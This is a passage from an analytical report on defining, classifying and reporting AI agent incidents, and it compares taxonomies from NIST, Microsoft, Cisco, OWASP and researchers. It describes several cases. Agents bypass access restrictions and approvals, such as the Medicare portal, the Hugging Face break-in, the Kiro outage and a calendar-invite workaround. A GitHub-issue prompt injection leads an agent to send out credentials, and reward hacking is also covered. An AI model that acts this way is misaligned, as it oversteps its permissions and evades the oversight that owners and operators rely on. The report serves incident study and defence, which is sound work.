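Three of the events below are already familiar: the mistaken email deletion, the hidden instruction in Bob's email and the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth took place on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal. It got round them and opened non-public files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*. TechRadar identifies the site as the Medicare portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and says the episode occurred during training or evaluation.

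In the table, "federal tests" means the two that Anthropic quotes. Each cell gives the condition that decides the answer.

| Event | Federal tests | CISA exercise | Control incident | OECD incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken email deletion | Unclear: the user lost availability, but the agent may have had authority | Probably not: the mailbox is outside the AI system | Probably not: the agent broke no policy or control | Yes, if losing the emails counts as harm |
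| Hijacked email agent | Yes: the stranger had no authority to see the calendar | Yes, if the disruption requires intervention | No: an adversarial source directed the agent | Yes, if the disclosure counts as harm |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes: the agents took private material without the owner's permission | Probably not: the servers were outside the AI system | Yes: the agents broke limits that OpenAI had set | Yes: the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials |
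| Medicare access | Yes: the agent opened non-public files without the owner's permission | Probably not: the portal is outside the AI system | Unclear: OpenAI did not impose the portal's restrictions | Unclear: opening the files may not count as harm |

The October definition covers only limits imposed by the agent's operator. In the Medicare case, an agent went around a barrier without being told to, but the Australian government had imposed that barrier. The event therefore qualifies only if OpenAI had its own rule, explicit or implicit, that its agents must respect other people's access restrictions. Most operators would say they have such a rule, but writing it down before a test begins would remove the doubt.

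The difference between operator and owner also matters when an operator tells an agent to get past a portal's restrictions. The agent's compliance would not be a control incident, because it was instructed, but the portal's owner would suffer the same intrusion. The federal tests handle this case better, because the operator has no authority to grant access to someone else's files.

How many of these four events count as incidents depends on the definition. Three or four qualify under the federal tests, at most one under the exercise definition, and one or two under the October definition. On these readings, the exercise definition can include only the hijacked agent, which the October definition excludes, so the two have no incidents in common even though CISA contributed to both.

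### What the disagreements do to reporting

The label affects who receives a report and what it contains. Under the October guidance, an organisation first meets any legal duty to report a cybersecurity incident, for example to CISA. It may then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the centres at NIST and the NSA that helped write the guidance. National Law Review says these voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why they occurred, not only on which systems it compromised.

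After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Hugging Face would report an intrusion, while OpenAI could also explain where its agents had not followed their instructions. A hijacked agent might appear only in the cybersecurity reports, and the mistaken email deletion might not appear in either set of reports.

A company could also exploit the vague terms to keep its figures low without lying. It could decide that an action was not significant or that no implicit policy existed, and an outsider would have trouble checking either decision. Even two careful companies could make these judgements differently, and their figures would then not be comparable.

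Late reports make the problem worse because victims may no longer be able to check what happened. Services Australia learned of the June intrusion on 10 September, 84 days later. Mitiga's executive says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, which would have left Services Australia six days to save its records from the day of the intrusion. He also says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. If those companies also kept logs for 90 days, their records of the breach would have been deleted by then.

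The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would set a much shorter deadline, requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. This makes the definition more important, because a supplier that isn't sure whether an event counts as an incident doesn't know whether it has three days to report it or no duty to report it.

NIST has begun work on broader guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice dated 2 November, announces a report on a workshop it held in May. The workshop covered harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. Participants discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, among other topics, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

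NIST may also add a Part B to SP 800-61 for harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. As MeriTalk describes it, Part B requires neither an attacker nor a broken control, so it would cover the mistaken email deletion. It would also cover the fraud in which a user has an agent send Bob a false invoice. NIST would still need separate categories within Part B to distinguish an agent that did what its user asked from one that did something its user never wanted.

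## What a usable classification of agent failures requires

If NIST divides agent failures into categories, it needs a way to tell good categories from bad ones. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) proposed six tests. Much like Anthropic, Howard and Longstaff complained that many organisations collected information about security incidents, but nobody could combine or compare it because each organisation used its own terms.

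They called a common language "a necessary prerequisite to systematic studies", which is the strongest form of the fourth premise in Anthropic's argument. But they refined their categories by classifying incidents that people had been reporting to CERT since 1989, so many of the records existed before the terms did.

### Six tests for a set of categories

The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that each event fits only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their nine kinds of agent failure are "not mutually exclusive". In their opening scenario, a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a project's recent GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) and update its documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to send the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server and delete the project's version history, and the agent does both. This is an indirect prompt injection,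 but it also fits their category of tool misuse.

They should also be exhaustive, meaning that every event has a place. Howard and Longstaff's own taxonomy fails this test when applied to agents. It describes an incident as a path in which an attacker uses a tool to exploit a weakness, acts on a target and obtains an unauthorised result that serves some objective. The agent that destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform leaves the attacker and the objective blank. (The taxonomy does include "autonomous agents", but as tools of attack such as viruses and worms.)

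Adding an "other" category makes any list technically exhaustive, but the incidents placed in it remain unclassified. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Categories are unambiguous when their definitions leave no doubt about where an event belongs. "Unauthorised access" is ambiguous for the PocketOS agent, which used a valid token that nobody had given it. Howard and Longstaff avoid this problem by defining "authorized" as approved by the owner or administrator. Under that definition, logging in with a stolen password is unauthorised even though the system accepts it. Bypassing a login can be authorised, for example during an approved security test.

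A classification is repeatable if different people classify the same failure the same way. Classifying the DataTalks.Club case by cause would not be repeatable, because three published accounts each gave a different cause.

People also have to accept the categories as logical and intuitive. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage involving Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, as an agent failure. According to the paper, Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon calls the outage user error. For companies to report their own incidents, they will have to accept categories that sometimes make their products look bad.

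Finally, the categories should be useful. "Loss of availability" is fairly clear, but it covers both an agent that deletes the wrong emails and a criminal who floods a server with traffic. Howard and Longstaff make the same criticism of schemes that sort attacks into a few kinds of result.

They expected any taxonomy to fall short on some of these tests, because a taxonomy only approximates reality and information about security incidents is often imprecise. The tests can also conflict. A scheme with the single category "incident" is exclusive, exhaustive and perfectly repeatable, but useless. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

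### Faults, errors and failures

Lists of agent failures often have overlapping categories because they mix causes with effects. Engineers who study dependable computing have long separated the two. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a causal chain of faults, errors and failures. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. A fault may lie dormant for years, and an error may disappear before it affects anyone.

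The attack through the GitHub issue follows this chain:

1. **Fault.** The agent can mistake text it reads for instructions, and it has the developer's full access to files and the network. Avižienis and colleagues call an internal fault like this a vulnerability. The hidden text is an external fault, and because it is malicious they also call it an attack.
2. **Error.** The attacker's instructions become part of the agent's plan. The developer has lost nothing yet, and a block on outgoing traffic could still prevent the leak.
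3. **Failure.** The agent sends the credentials and deletes the version history.

One system's failure can then become a fault for another. If the attacker uses the stolen credentials to enter the developer's cloud account, the leak is an effect in the first chain and a cause in the second.

When an agent follows a hidden instruction to delete a version history, "prompt injection" describes the external fault and "data loss" describes part of the failure. Both labels are correct, so sharper definitions would not make the two categories exclusive. Each can also happen alone, because an agent may ignore a hidden instruction or delete a version history by mistake. Suppose a database has 30 entries labelled prompt injection and 40 labelled data loss. Unless readers know how many events carry both labels, they can tell only that there were between 40 and 70 events.

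*Agent DoG* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting unsafe steps in an agent's activity, makes the same objection to lists that treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as parallel categories. It proposes three separate dimensions: the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the harm that results. But its introduction treats unauthorised access as a harm, while a later passage treats it as a form of agent behaviour. Even when the dimensions are separated, the terms within them evidently still need to be defined.

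The chain from fault to error to failure also describes incidents without an attacker. At DataTalks.Club, the fault was replacing the current state file with an old one that listed the live platform. The error was a plan to delete everything listed in that file, and the failure was the deletion. Avižienis and colleagues have a class for deliberate acts without malicious aims, such as an operator breaking a procedure without realising what damage this could do. They reserve this class for people, but it is another sign that engineers had most of the concepts well before AI agents.

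### Seven questions for each incident

A tie-breaking rule can make overlapping categories exclusive. Howard and Longstaff, for example, record only the most sophisticated tool an attacker uses. Their rule works, but it discards information an investigator may need. A record can keep that information by listing the cause, the agent's authority, the act and its consequences separately.

The table answers seven such questions for the GitHub attack and for Anthropic's hypothetical agent that worked out employees' salaries.

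| Question | GitHub attack | Salary deduction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the act? | Text planted by an attacker | The agent's own approach to its work |
| What was permitted? | Every step | Every step |
| What was intended? | The developer wanted a summary and updated documentation | The administrator wanted to keep salary records from the agent |
| Which layer failed? | Model and harness: they let outside text direct the agent | Environment: it held offer letters where the agent could read them |
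| What was done? | The agent sent out credentials and deleted files | The agent combined documents to deduce salaries |
| Who was harmed? | The developer | The employees |
| Can it be undone? | Partly: the developer can replace the credentials, and restore the files if a copy exists | No, once someone has read the figures |

The two events have the same answer on permission but differ on the other six. A database that recorded only permission would treat them as the same, although replacing credentials would not help the employees. A database that recorded only the act would likewise group the GitHub attack with the DataTalks.Club case because both involved deletion, although only the GitHub attack calls for a search for an intruder.

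A classification should allow more than one answer to some questions. For permission, a record should state both what the agent's credentials allowed and what the owner had approved, since the two differed at PocketOS. More than one layer may also have failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports on 41 entries in the public AI Incident Database, to which expert annotators gave an average of 3.78 technical causes each. The annotators marked each label as "known" or "potential", and 51 percent of the labels were potential. Requiring one definite cause per incident would have hidden most of this uncertainty.

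A classification should describe what the agent did without judging it. Howard and Longstaff use plain verbs such as read, copy, modify and delete, and record separately whether the result was authorised. "The agent read the file" can then stay in the record even if investigators later change their minds about whether the agent should have read it.

How an organisation deploys an agent strongly affects whether anyone can undo the harm it causes. Wang and colleagues compare the Replit and Kiro cases with a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist. The journalist could close the window, but Jason Lemkin learned of the Replit deletion only afterwards, and the people affected by the Kiro outage had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues also identified 12 kinds of failure in 695 incidents, and all 12 occurred at both low and high levels of autonomy.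 A reader therefore cannot tell from the model's name or the kind of failure alone whether anyone could have intervened.

Answering seven questions takes more work than answering one, and public sources often lack the information. Wang and colleagues divided autonomy into only two levels because incident reports rarely gave consistent details, such as approval requirements. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. An operator with complete logs could answer most of the questions, but someone working from a newspaper story would have to leave several blank.

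### Does harm need a list of kinds?

If records describe harm only in free text, someone has to read and sort every description before counting the different kinds of harm. Some laws already require companies to sort incidents by kind of harm, because the reporting deadline depends on it. Under the EU AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

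*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) offers one of the longest lists, with 66 types of harm in 11 categories. It separates harms to people from harms to everything else, including companies, infrastructure and the environment. Khan and Prithula argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability are too narrow for harms that spread well beyond a computer system. Their list handles some cases that those three properties describe badly. An agent's unwanted purchase is a "loss of money and assets", and the salary deduction is a "loss of financial privacy".

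Khan and Prithula want the categories to be mutually exclusive. They considered removing each one and concluded that this would always leave some morally important harm that the others couldn't express. They also checked the list against more than 1,500 AI incidents and the harms in 16 works of science fiction. These exercises test whether the list leaves anything out, but not whether two people would use it in the same way. The salary deduction, for example, could also go under "surveillance and privacy", which is in a different category. And although the list is meant to cover effects, it includes "exposure to cyberattack", which describes a source of danger as much as a harm.

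They also reasonably treat reversibility and duration as important to how serious a harm is, but they rank reversibility by category. They place economic and corporate harm, which includes the loss of business data, tenth of 11, among the easiest to reverse. Yet Grigorev recovered his database only because Amazon's staff found a surviving copy. Without that copy, the same kind of harm would have been permanent. A classification should therefore record reversibility separately for each incident.

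A short list of harms is probably enough to classify agent incidents. *Agent DoG* has ten kinds, including privacy, financial, physical and reputational harm. A longer list can describe incidents more precisely, but it gives the people using it more opportunities to disagree.

### How closely do coders agree?

Researchers test whether categories are repeatable by asking two people, called coders, to classify the same incidents separately. The share of incidents on which they agree can be misleading, because some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

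κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into attacks, misuse and failures without an attacker. The first coder's counts are 50, 30 and 20, and the second's are 60, 20 and 20. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. If they actually agree on 70 incidents, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, which researchers commonly call moderate agreement.

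The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is much larger than the others. Suppose two coders each label 100 incidents, 90 as attacks and ten as failures without an attacker. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so if they agree on 90 incidents, kappa is only 0.44. They agree on only five of the ten incidents that each labeled as failures without an attacker.

Some studies of agent failures report how closely their coders agreed. Before Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents, two team members separately screened 50 candidates, either including each one or choosing one of three reasons to exclude it. Their kappa of 0.85 shows good agreement on what counts as a failure between people and agents, but it doesn't measure agreement on which of the 12 kinds of failure occurred. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a kappa of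 0.88 from Cemri and colleagues, whose human coders used 14 categories for failures in systems of several agents. Those categories came from records of the systems running, which contain far more detail than a typical press report.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an even higher figure for a related task. Two people sorted 30 cases in which AI judges had wrongly assessed a phone-operating agent's work, and they agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.957. The paper attributes this agreement to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour. The coders could also see the agent's instructions, its actions and the correct outcome.

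Agreement between coders varies more in studies of other AI incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 on 31 breakdowns in services that run AI models, but the coders had only four categories of cause, and the researchers had already revised the rules after a trial. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 150 incidents involving children, with acceptable agreement on the kind of harm but only moderate agreement on the kind of failure. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found the most disagreement over harm when three of its authors labelled five incidents, though two of them had much less background in the subject than the third. These results don't settle whether causes or harms are harder to classify.

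Perfect agreement can also hide a problem with the categories. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta gave the same labels to all 20 incidents they compared, for a kappa of 1.00. But the engineer flagged four cases as ambiguous. In two of them, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the incidents belonged to one category by mechanism and another by consequence. The categories mixed causes with effects, and both coders happened to resolve the overlap in the same way. With only 20 incidents, perfect agreement is also still compatible with disagreement on up to about 14 percent of similar incidents.

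Coders can also agree on a wrong classification, for example because they read the same inaccurate article. None of these figures separately measures agreement on what an agent was permitted to do or what its user wanted. There appears to be no published kappa for either question on real agent incidents, so Anthropic's expectation that shared terms would make such incidents comparable remains largely untested.

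### Can a definition depend on intent?

A definition can include intent even if nobody can observe it, as security's existing terms already do. Howard and Longstaff define an attack as a series of intentional steps, and NIST defines misuse as deliberate. Without intent, a classification would put a fraudster's false invoice in the same category as one that an agent sent by mistake.

Engineers have also had to accept some judgement in defining failure. Avižienis and colleagues assess a failure against what a system is meant to do, because a system can comply with its written specification and still do something unacceptable, which people may recognise only from its consequences. They keep this definition even though they concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

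The objection is stronger against a record that contains only someone's conclusion about intent. If an entry on Anthropic's email example reads "the user did not want this", a later reviewer can't check it. A better entry would include the exact instruction, the number of emails that matched it, whether the agent asked for confirmation, and what the user did when she noticed the deletion. It would give the investigator's verdict separately. A reviewer might decide that the instruction plainly covered all 478 emails, but the reviewer and the investigator would have the same evidence, and anyone could see why they disagreed.

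Evidence of what a user wanted varies in strength. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval leaves little doubt. When the agent sends Bob the week's calendar, the only evidence may be the user's later complaint, which is weaker because people can misremember what they wanted or have a reason to shift the blame. The record should therefore show the date of each piece of evidence and who supplied it. It should also allow "unknown" as a verdict, so an investigator doesn't have to guess.

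Keeping every instruction and message would help investigators but could expose users' private information, a problem Sidhu and colleagues raise about logging in general. Operators can preserve some of the most useful evidence without keeping everything. In Anthropic's example of the agent that sent a message through a calendar invitation, the missing fact was why the agent had no email access, which an administrator could have recorded in one sentence when setting up the account.

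## Existing agent taxonomies and the dispute over who sets the terms

Companies, non-profits and academics have published several schemes for classifying what goes wrong with agents. If those schemes cover harm without an attacker, then the terms Anthropic asked for already exist, and the problem is that people don't share them.

A good test is Anthropic's example of an agent that had no email access and passed on a message by typing it into a calendar invitation. Suppose the administrator had withheld email so that a person would approve every message the agent sent.

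### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. According to the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system could fail and the effects of each. The team separated failures that are new with agents, such as agent impersonation, from older ones that agents make worse, such as memory poisoning. The whitepaper covers safety failures as well as security failures.

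Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of tests on deployed agents. An attacker can plant instructions in a plugin or tool description that the agent later loads, show the agent on-screen text that a person wouldn't notice, or introduce material early in a long session to bias later decisions. Goal hijacking changes the agent's final goal through instructions that look like part of its task. In "inter-agent trust escalation", a compromised agent claims a false identity or more permissions than it has. The other two are abuse of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, and disclosure of an agent's internal workings, which helps attackers plan.

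All seven categories are attacks or things that help an attack. Their names mix techniques, components and effects, so the categories also overlap. A malicious MCP server whose tool description makes an agent reveal its system prompt would fit at least three of them.

The calendar message comes closest to an older category, "human-in-the-loop bypass", in which an agent acts without the human approval it was supposed to get. Microsoft reports that its testers exploited this failure more consistently than any other. They wore down approvers with repeated requests, or split an action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. The category's name fits the calendar agent, which avoided the same kind of control without anyone pushing it to. However, the evidence for the category comes from testers acting as attackers.

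### Cisco's objectives and techniques

The first version of Cisco's framework had no objective for failures that an agent causes by itself. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) listed 19 objectives, which it defined as "high-level attacker goals". It placed 40 techniques for reaching these goals, and 112 more detailed subtechniques, under the objectives. A separate list covered 25 kinds of harmful content.

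Nine months later, version 2 added an objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures. The name is a little odd in a scheme of attackers' goals, since nobody aims at these failures. It has three techniques:

- **Excessive Agency:** the agent goes beyond the authority it was given, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool outside its task.
- **Goal Drift:** the agent changes course without an identifiable outside instruction, for example by adding work that nobody authorised.
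- **Reward Hacking:** the agent pursues the appearance of success, for example by working around a check on its work.

Cisco files the Replit database deletion under Excessive Agency and the Hugging Face intrusion under both Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency. The calendar message also belongs under Excessive Agency, because the agent skipped an approval.

Cisco has written a long specification for each category, which it calls a constitution, with rules for hard cases and examples of what falls inside and outside the category. It argues that no person can keep so much detail in mind, but an AI model can apply the whole text to every case. Its announcement gives no figures for how accurately models do this.

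The rules themselves are useful. A reviewer looks at the agent's whole run and distinguishes a brief lapse that the agent corrects from one that leads to harm. If the agent deleted its own text from the invitation before anyone read it, that could count as a correction, but it would not count if the user found the text and deleted it. A verified rollback may remove the label for a harmful outcome, but the fact that the agent exceeded its authority stays on the record.

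### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, written for people who build and defend agents, lists risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents. It complements OWASP's list for language models, whose entry on excessive agency would cover the calendar message if the calendar tool could do more than the agent's work required.

MITRE ATLAS applies the approach of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to AI systems. It arranges attacks by the attacker's goal and technique. The calendar message has no attacker, so it doesn't fit naturally into ATLAS.

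Chang and colleagues rated both schemes, along with NIST's attack taxonomy and other industry frameworks, on seven dimensions such as supply-chain coverage and treatment of agents and tools. Cisco's framework received "yes" on all seven, and no other scheme received more than one "yes". Cisco chose the dimensions and sells security products, so the scores are weak evidence of quality. None of the dimensions covers failures that occur without an attacker.

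### Two schemes with independent dimensions

Researchers have tried to avoid overlapping labels by describing each event in several independent ways. *AgentDoG*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists eight sources of risk, 11 failure modes and ten kinds of harm. These 29 labels can form 880 combinations, each of which would need its own entry in a single list.

Two of the eight sources don't require an adversary. One is unreliable information the agent comes across, and the other is a failure in the agent's own decisions, including "misalignment with task intent". The calendar message fits the second. For the failure mode, a reviewer could choose either an action taken without confirmation or improper tool use, which includes using a harmless tool where policy forbids it. The harm depends on what the message said and who read it.

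Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. They describe each family by four attributes:

- the part of the system affected, such as memory or tools;
- the boundary where the trouble enters or spreads, such as between agent and tool;
- the security property violated;
- the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat.

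A threat can have several labels under each attribute. The fourth attribute concerns the research, so it doesn't describe how a particular incident happened.

Several of these labels fit the calendar message. The agent misused a tool, and it violated what Baek and colleagues call "action and authorization integrity", which requires an agent to act within the authority delegated to it. That definition doesn't mention an attacker, but their threat families generally do. Unauthorised action is described as something an agent "is induced" to perform, and deceptive misalignment is included only if somebody induced it, implanted it or could exploit it as a security failure.

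The phrase "could exploit" might bring the calendar case back into scope, because an attacker who knew that the agent worked around missing permissions could take advantage of that tendency. The scheme would then cover the tendency as a weakness, but it would still have no clear place for the message that the agent sent on its own.

Baek and colleagues also observe that permitted operations can add up to an unauthorised course of action. Anthropic's salary example closely fits this description, although Baek and colleagues are writing about agents that someone has induced to misbehave.

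### The calendar message in six schemes

The table compares the calendar message with a version in which the agent sends the same message because an attacker instructed it to through hidden text.

| Scheme | Sorts by | No attacker | Hidden text from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A mixture of technique, component and effect | Nearest fit: human-in-the-loop bypass | Cross-domain prompt injection |
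| OWASP | Risk or weakness in a product | Excessive agency, or tool misuse | Prompt injection, or goal hijacking |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's aim and technique | No natural entry | Indirect prompt injection |
| Cisco | Objective, then technique | Excessive Agency | Goal Hijacking |
| *AgentDoG* | Source, failure mode and harm | The agent's own failure; improper tool use; harm unclear | Indirect prompt injection; improper tool use; harm unclear |
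| Baek and colleagues | Part affected, boundary, property and architecture | Suitable labels, but no clear threat family | Indirect prompt injection, affecting reasoning and planning |

All six schemes can describe the attack, and most of their names for it translate easily. Microsoft, for example, calls indirect prompt injection "cross-domain prompt injection".

The schemes differ in how they classify the event when there is no attacker. OWASP, Cisco and *AgentDoG* cover it, Microsoft's scheme covers it if its categories are read somewhat loosely, and the other two barely cover it or omit it. Terms for it therefore exist, but people who work from catalogues of attacks may never see them. OWASP introduced its term before Anthropic's filing, and Cisco added its new category afterwards.

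The labels also convey different facts. OWASP's describes how somebody set up the product, while Cisco's describes what the agent did. *AgentDoG* adds where the failure came from and has a place to record its consequences. Converting an *AgentDoG* record into Cisco's scheme would lose the kind of harm. Converting an Excessive Agency label into *AgentDoG*'s scheme would mean going back to the log, because the label covers both skipping an approval and using a tool outside the task, which *AgentDoG* treats as separate failure modes.

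Cisco's label also depends on the assumption that the administrator withheld email deliberately. Otherwise, the agent skipped no approval.

### When the same label means different things

A term that taxonomies define differently can cause more trouble than a missing term, because nobody notices that the definitions differ. Goal hijacking is one example. If a user openly persuades an agent to explain how to make a poison, Cisco would classify this as goal hijacking, since it moved jailbreaks into that category. Baek and colleagues put jailbreaks in a different family from goal hijacking. Microsoft limits the term to instructions that appear to serve the agent's legitimate task, which would exclude this request.

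"Excessive agency" can distort a count in a similar way. A company might have ten agents that only need to read email but can also send it, and one of them might send a message it shouldn't. The company would have ten cases of excessive agency under OWASP's definition, which concerns how a system is set up, but only one under Cisco's, which concerns what an agent does.

A code can change meaning even within one organisation's scheme. In Cisco's, OB-002 meant Jailbreak in version 1 and means Agentic Autonomy Failures in version 2. A customer who stored only the code could mistake earlier jailbreaks for autonomy failures.

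Researchers can sometimes reconcile inconsistent terms after publication. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources that often used different names for similar mechanisms. They wrote rules for deciding when two descriptions referred to the same attack, coded the sources independently and had someone resolve the disagreements. They identified 284 distinct attacks in eight classes.

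The researchers supplied definitions after the sources had appeared, which partly answers the claim that nobody can count harms without an agreed definition. However, they counted kinds of attack, not incidents, and accepted only sources with enough technical detail to identify an attack path, an effect or a safeguard. They also excluded ordinary model errors, so the exercise doesn't show that supplying definitions afterwards would work for failures without an attacker.

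### Extending the existing frameworks

Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among those that asked for "overlays" or "profiles", which adapt a general document to a particular use. Organisations could then keep their existing controls and add any that agents require.

An extension usually keeps the scope of the document it extends, so it might not cover the calendar message. Anthropic points out that SP 800-218A, NIST's guidance on secure AI development, excludes deployment and operation. A profile that kept this limit could help a developer design the calendar tool, but it wouldn't help an investigator classify what the agent did with the tool. The possible Part B of NIST's incident-response guide would avoid this problem by widening the scope.

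Extending the frameworks and agreeing on new terms are therefore compatible. Anthropic calls NIST's earlier decisions about scope reasonable and asks for definitions on which later guidance can build. It wants NIST to define failures while leaving the design of agents open. For example, it warns that prescribing now how agents should trust one another could lock in methods that don't suit later systems. This is how it can ask for shared terms and still regard the unsettled meaning of "AI agent" as partly healthy. (NIST's January notice in the Federal Register (2026) wrote of "AI agent systems" and gave "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for them.)

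This position is harder to hold because Anthropic itself argues that conventions for using a new technology safely come more from experience than from advance design, as when people learned not to put credit card numbers in emails. People also learn from experience which failures need separate names, so the argument counts against early definitions as well as early rules.

### Who gains from a standard

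NIST's guidance is voluntary, but courts, insurers and government buyers may come to rely on it. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one company's design, other companies will have to build to it, giving the first company a lasting advantage. Their main example is agent identity, where several commenters promoted their own systems as the foundation. They don't claim that standards will necessarily harm competition, and they think the field is currently too fragmented for a single company to dictate the framework.

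Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published ten design principles on 27 October 2026, after more than 600 responses to an earlier paper. One principle is to separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, which is close to the distinction the calendar case depends on. NIST plans to follow the principles with a practice guide that includes example systems built from commercially available technology. The concern about favouring particular companies applies more to those examples than to the principles, because a buyer may treat the products in a government example as the safe choice.

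A definition can also favour one design over another. One company's agents might ask for approval before sending any message, while another's never ask. If NIST defined a failure as bypassing human approval, only the first company could report failures, and the second would look safer because it had fewer controls. A definition based on whether the agent acted against its operator's wishes would apply to both.

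The international standards organisations ISO and IEC also have a stake in the outcome. The filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list include one from Japan's national body for SC 42, the two organisations' joint committee on AI. Commenters also cited ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Companies that work across borders would benefit if any terms NIST chose matched the international ones.

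### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

A government can also change its own terms by order. In June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. By October, NIST had switched to "super intelligence", or SI, a change Biometric Update traces to a September executive order. NIST's identity project now has "SI Agent" in its title, while the first post in NIST's series about the project has "Agentic AI" in its title.

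Outside the government, people still use the old term, "agentic AI", as Truong-Le and colleagues do in their November review. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, whereas NIST's term "SI agent" covers even an agent that only books meeting rooms.

If agencies use "SI" for exactly the systems they used to call AI, a reader who knows about the change can translate between the two terms without losing anything. The change is therefore less damaging than "goal hijacking", whose scope varies from one scheme to the next. It can still cause problems, because official status gives a term authority within the government but doesn't make it common. Someone who searches for reports on "AI agents" may miss federal documents, and a foreign reader could take an "SI incident" to involve a machine beyond human ability.

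### Settling terms now or waiting

The best reason to settle terms now is that companies are already building products around incompatible ones. Cisco uses its written definitions to detect failures, retrain its detectors, explain decisions to customers and review compliance, and each use makes the definitions harder to change later. Truong-Le and colleagues could reconcile different names because their sources described the attacks in detail, but without agreed terms, today's incident records may also omit facts that later researchers will need.

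The case for waiting is that early categories become outdated quickly. Microsoft says a year of testing confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and revealed failures it hadn't expected. The first version of its taxonomy had no dedicated category for agents that operate a computer through its screen. If NIST had adopted that version as a standard in April 2025, the standard would have had the same gap.

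The systems are also changing fast. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that later deleted Summer Yue's emails, launched in January 2026. According to Microsoft, people created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Cisco's taxonomy needed a new top-level category within nine months of its first version, and a government standard would probably take longer to revise.

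These arguments apply to different terms. The names of attack techniques depend on current products and protocols, so it makes sense to let Microsoft, Cisco and others keep revising them. Terms for what an agent was permitted to do, what its operator wanted, who instructed it and what happened don't depend on any particular design. An investigator could have asked about all four in the case of the calendar message before MCP existed, and could ask about them for agents that nobody has built yet.

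NIST could define this small set of terms now and let each organisation add its own labels for techniques. A Cisco customer and an *AgentDoG* user would still label the calendar message differently, but both would record that the agent had permission to edit the invitation, that the administrator wanted a person to approve its messages, and that nobody told the agent to get around that requirement. Organisations could reduce the remaining confusion by recording which version of a scheme they used and never giving an old code a new meaning.

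## Measuring how well agents resist attack

A shared term is not enough to make agent hijacking easy to measure, even though the published taxonomies largely agree on what it is and a tester can usually tell whether an agent carried out the attacker's task. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether attempts or tasks are counted.

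### Attempts, tasks or agents

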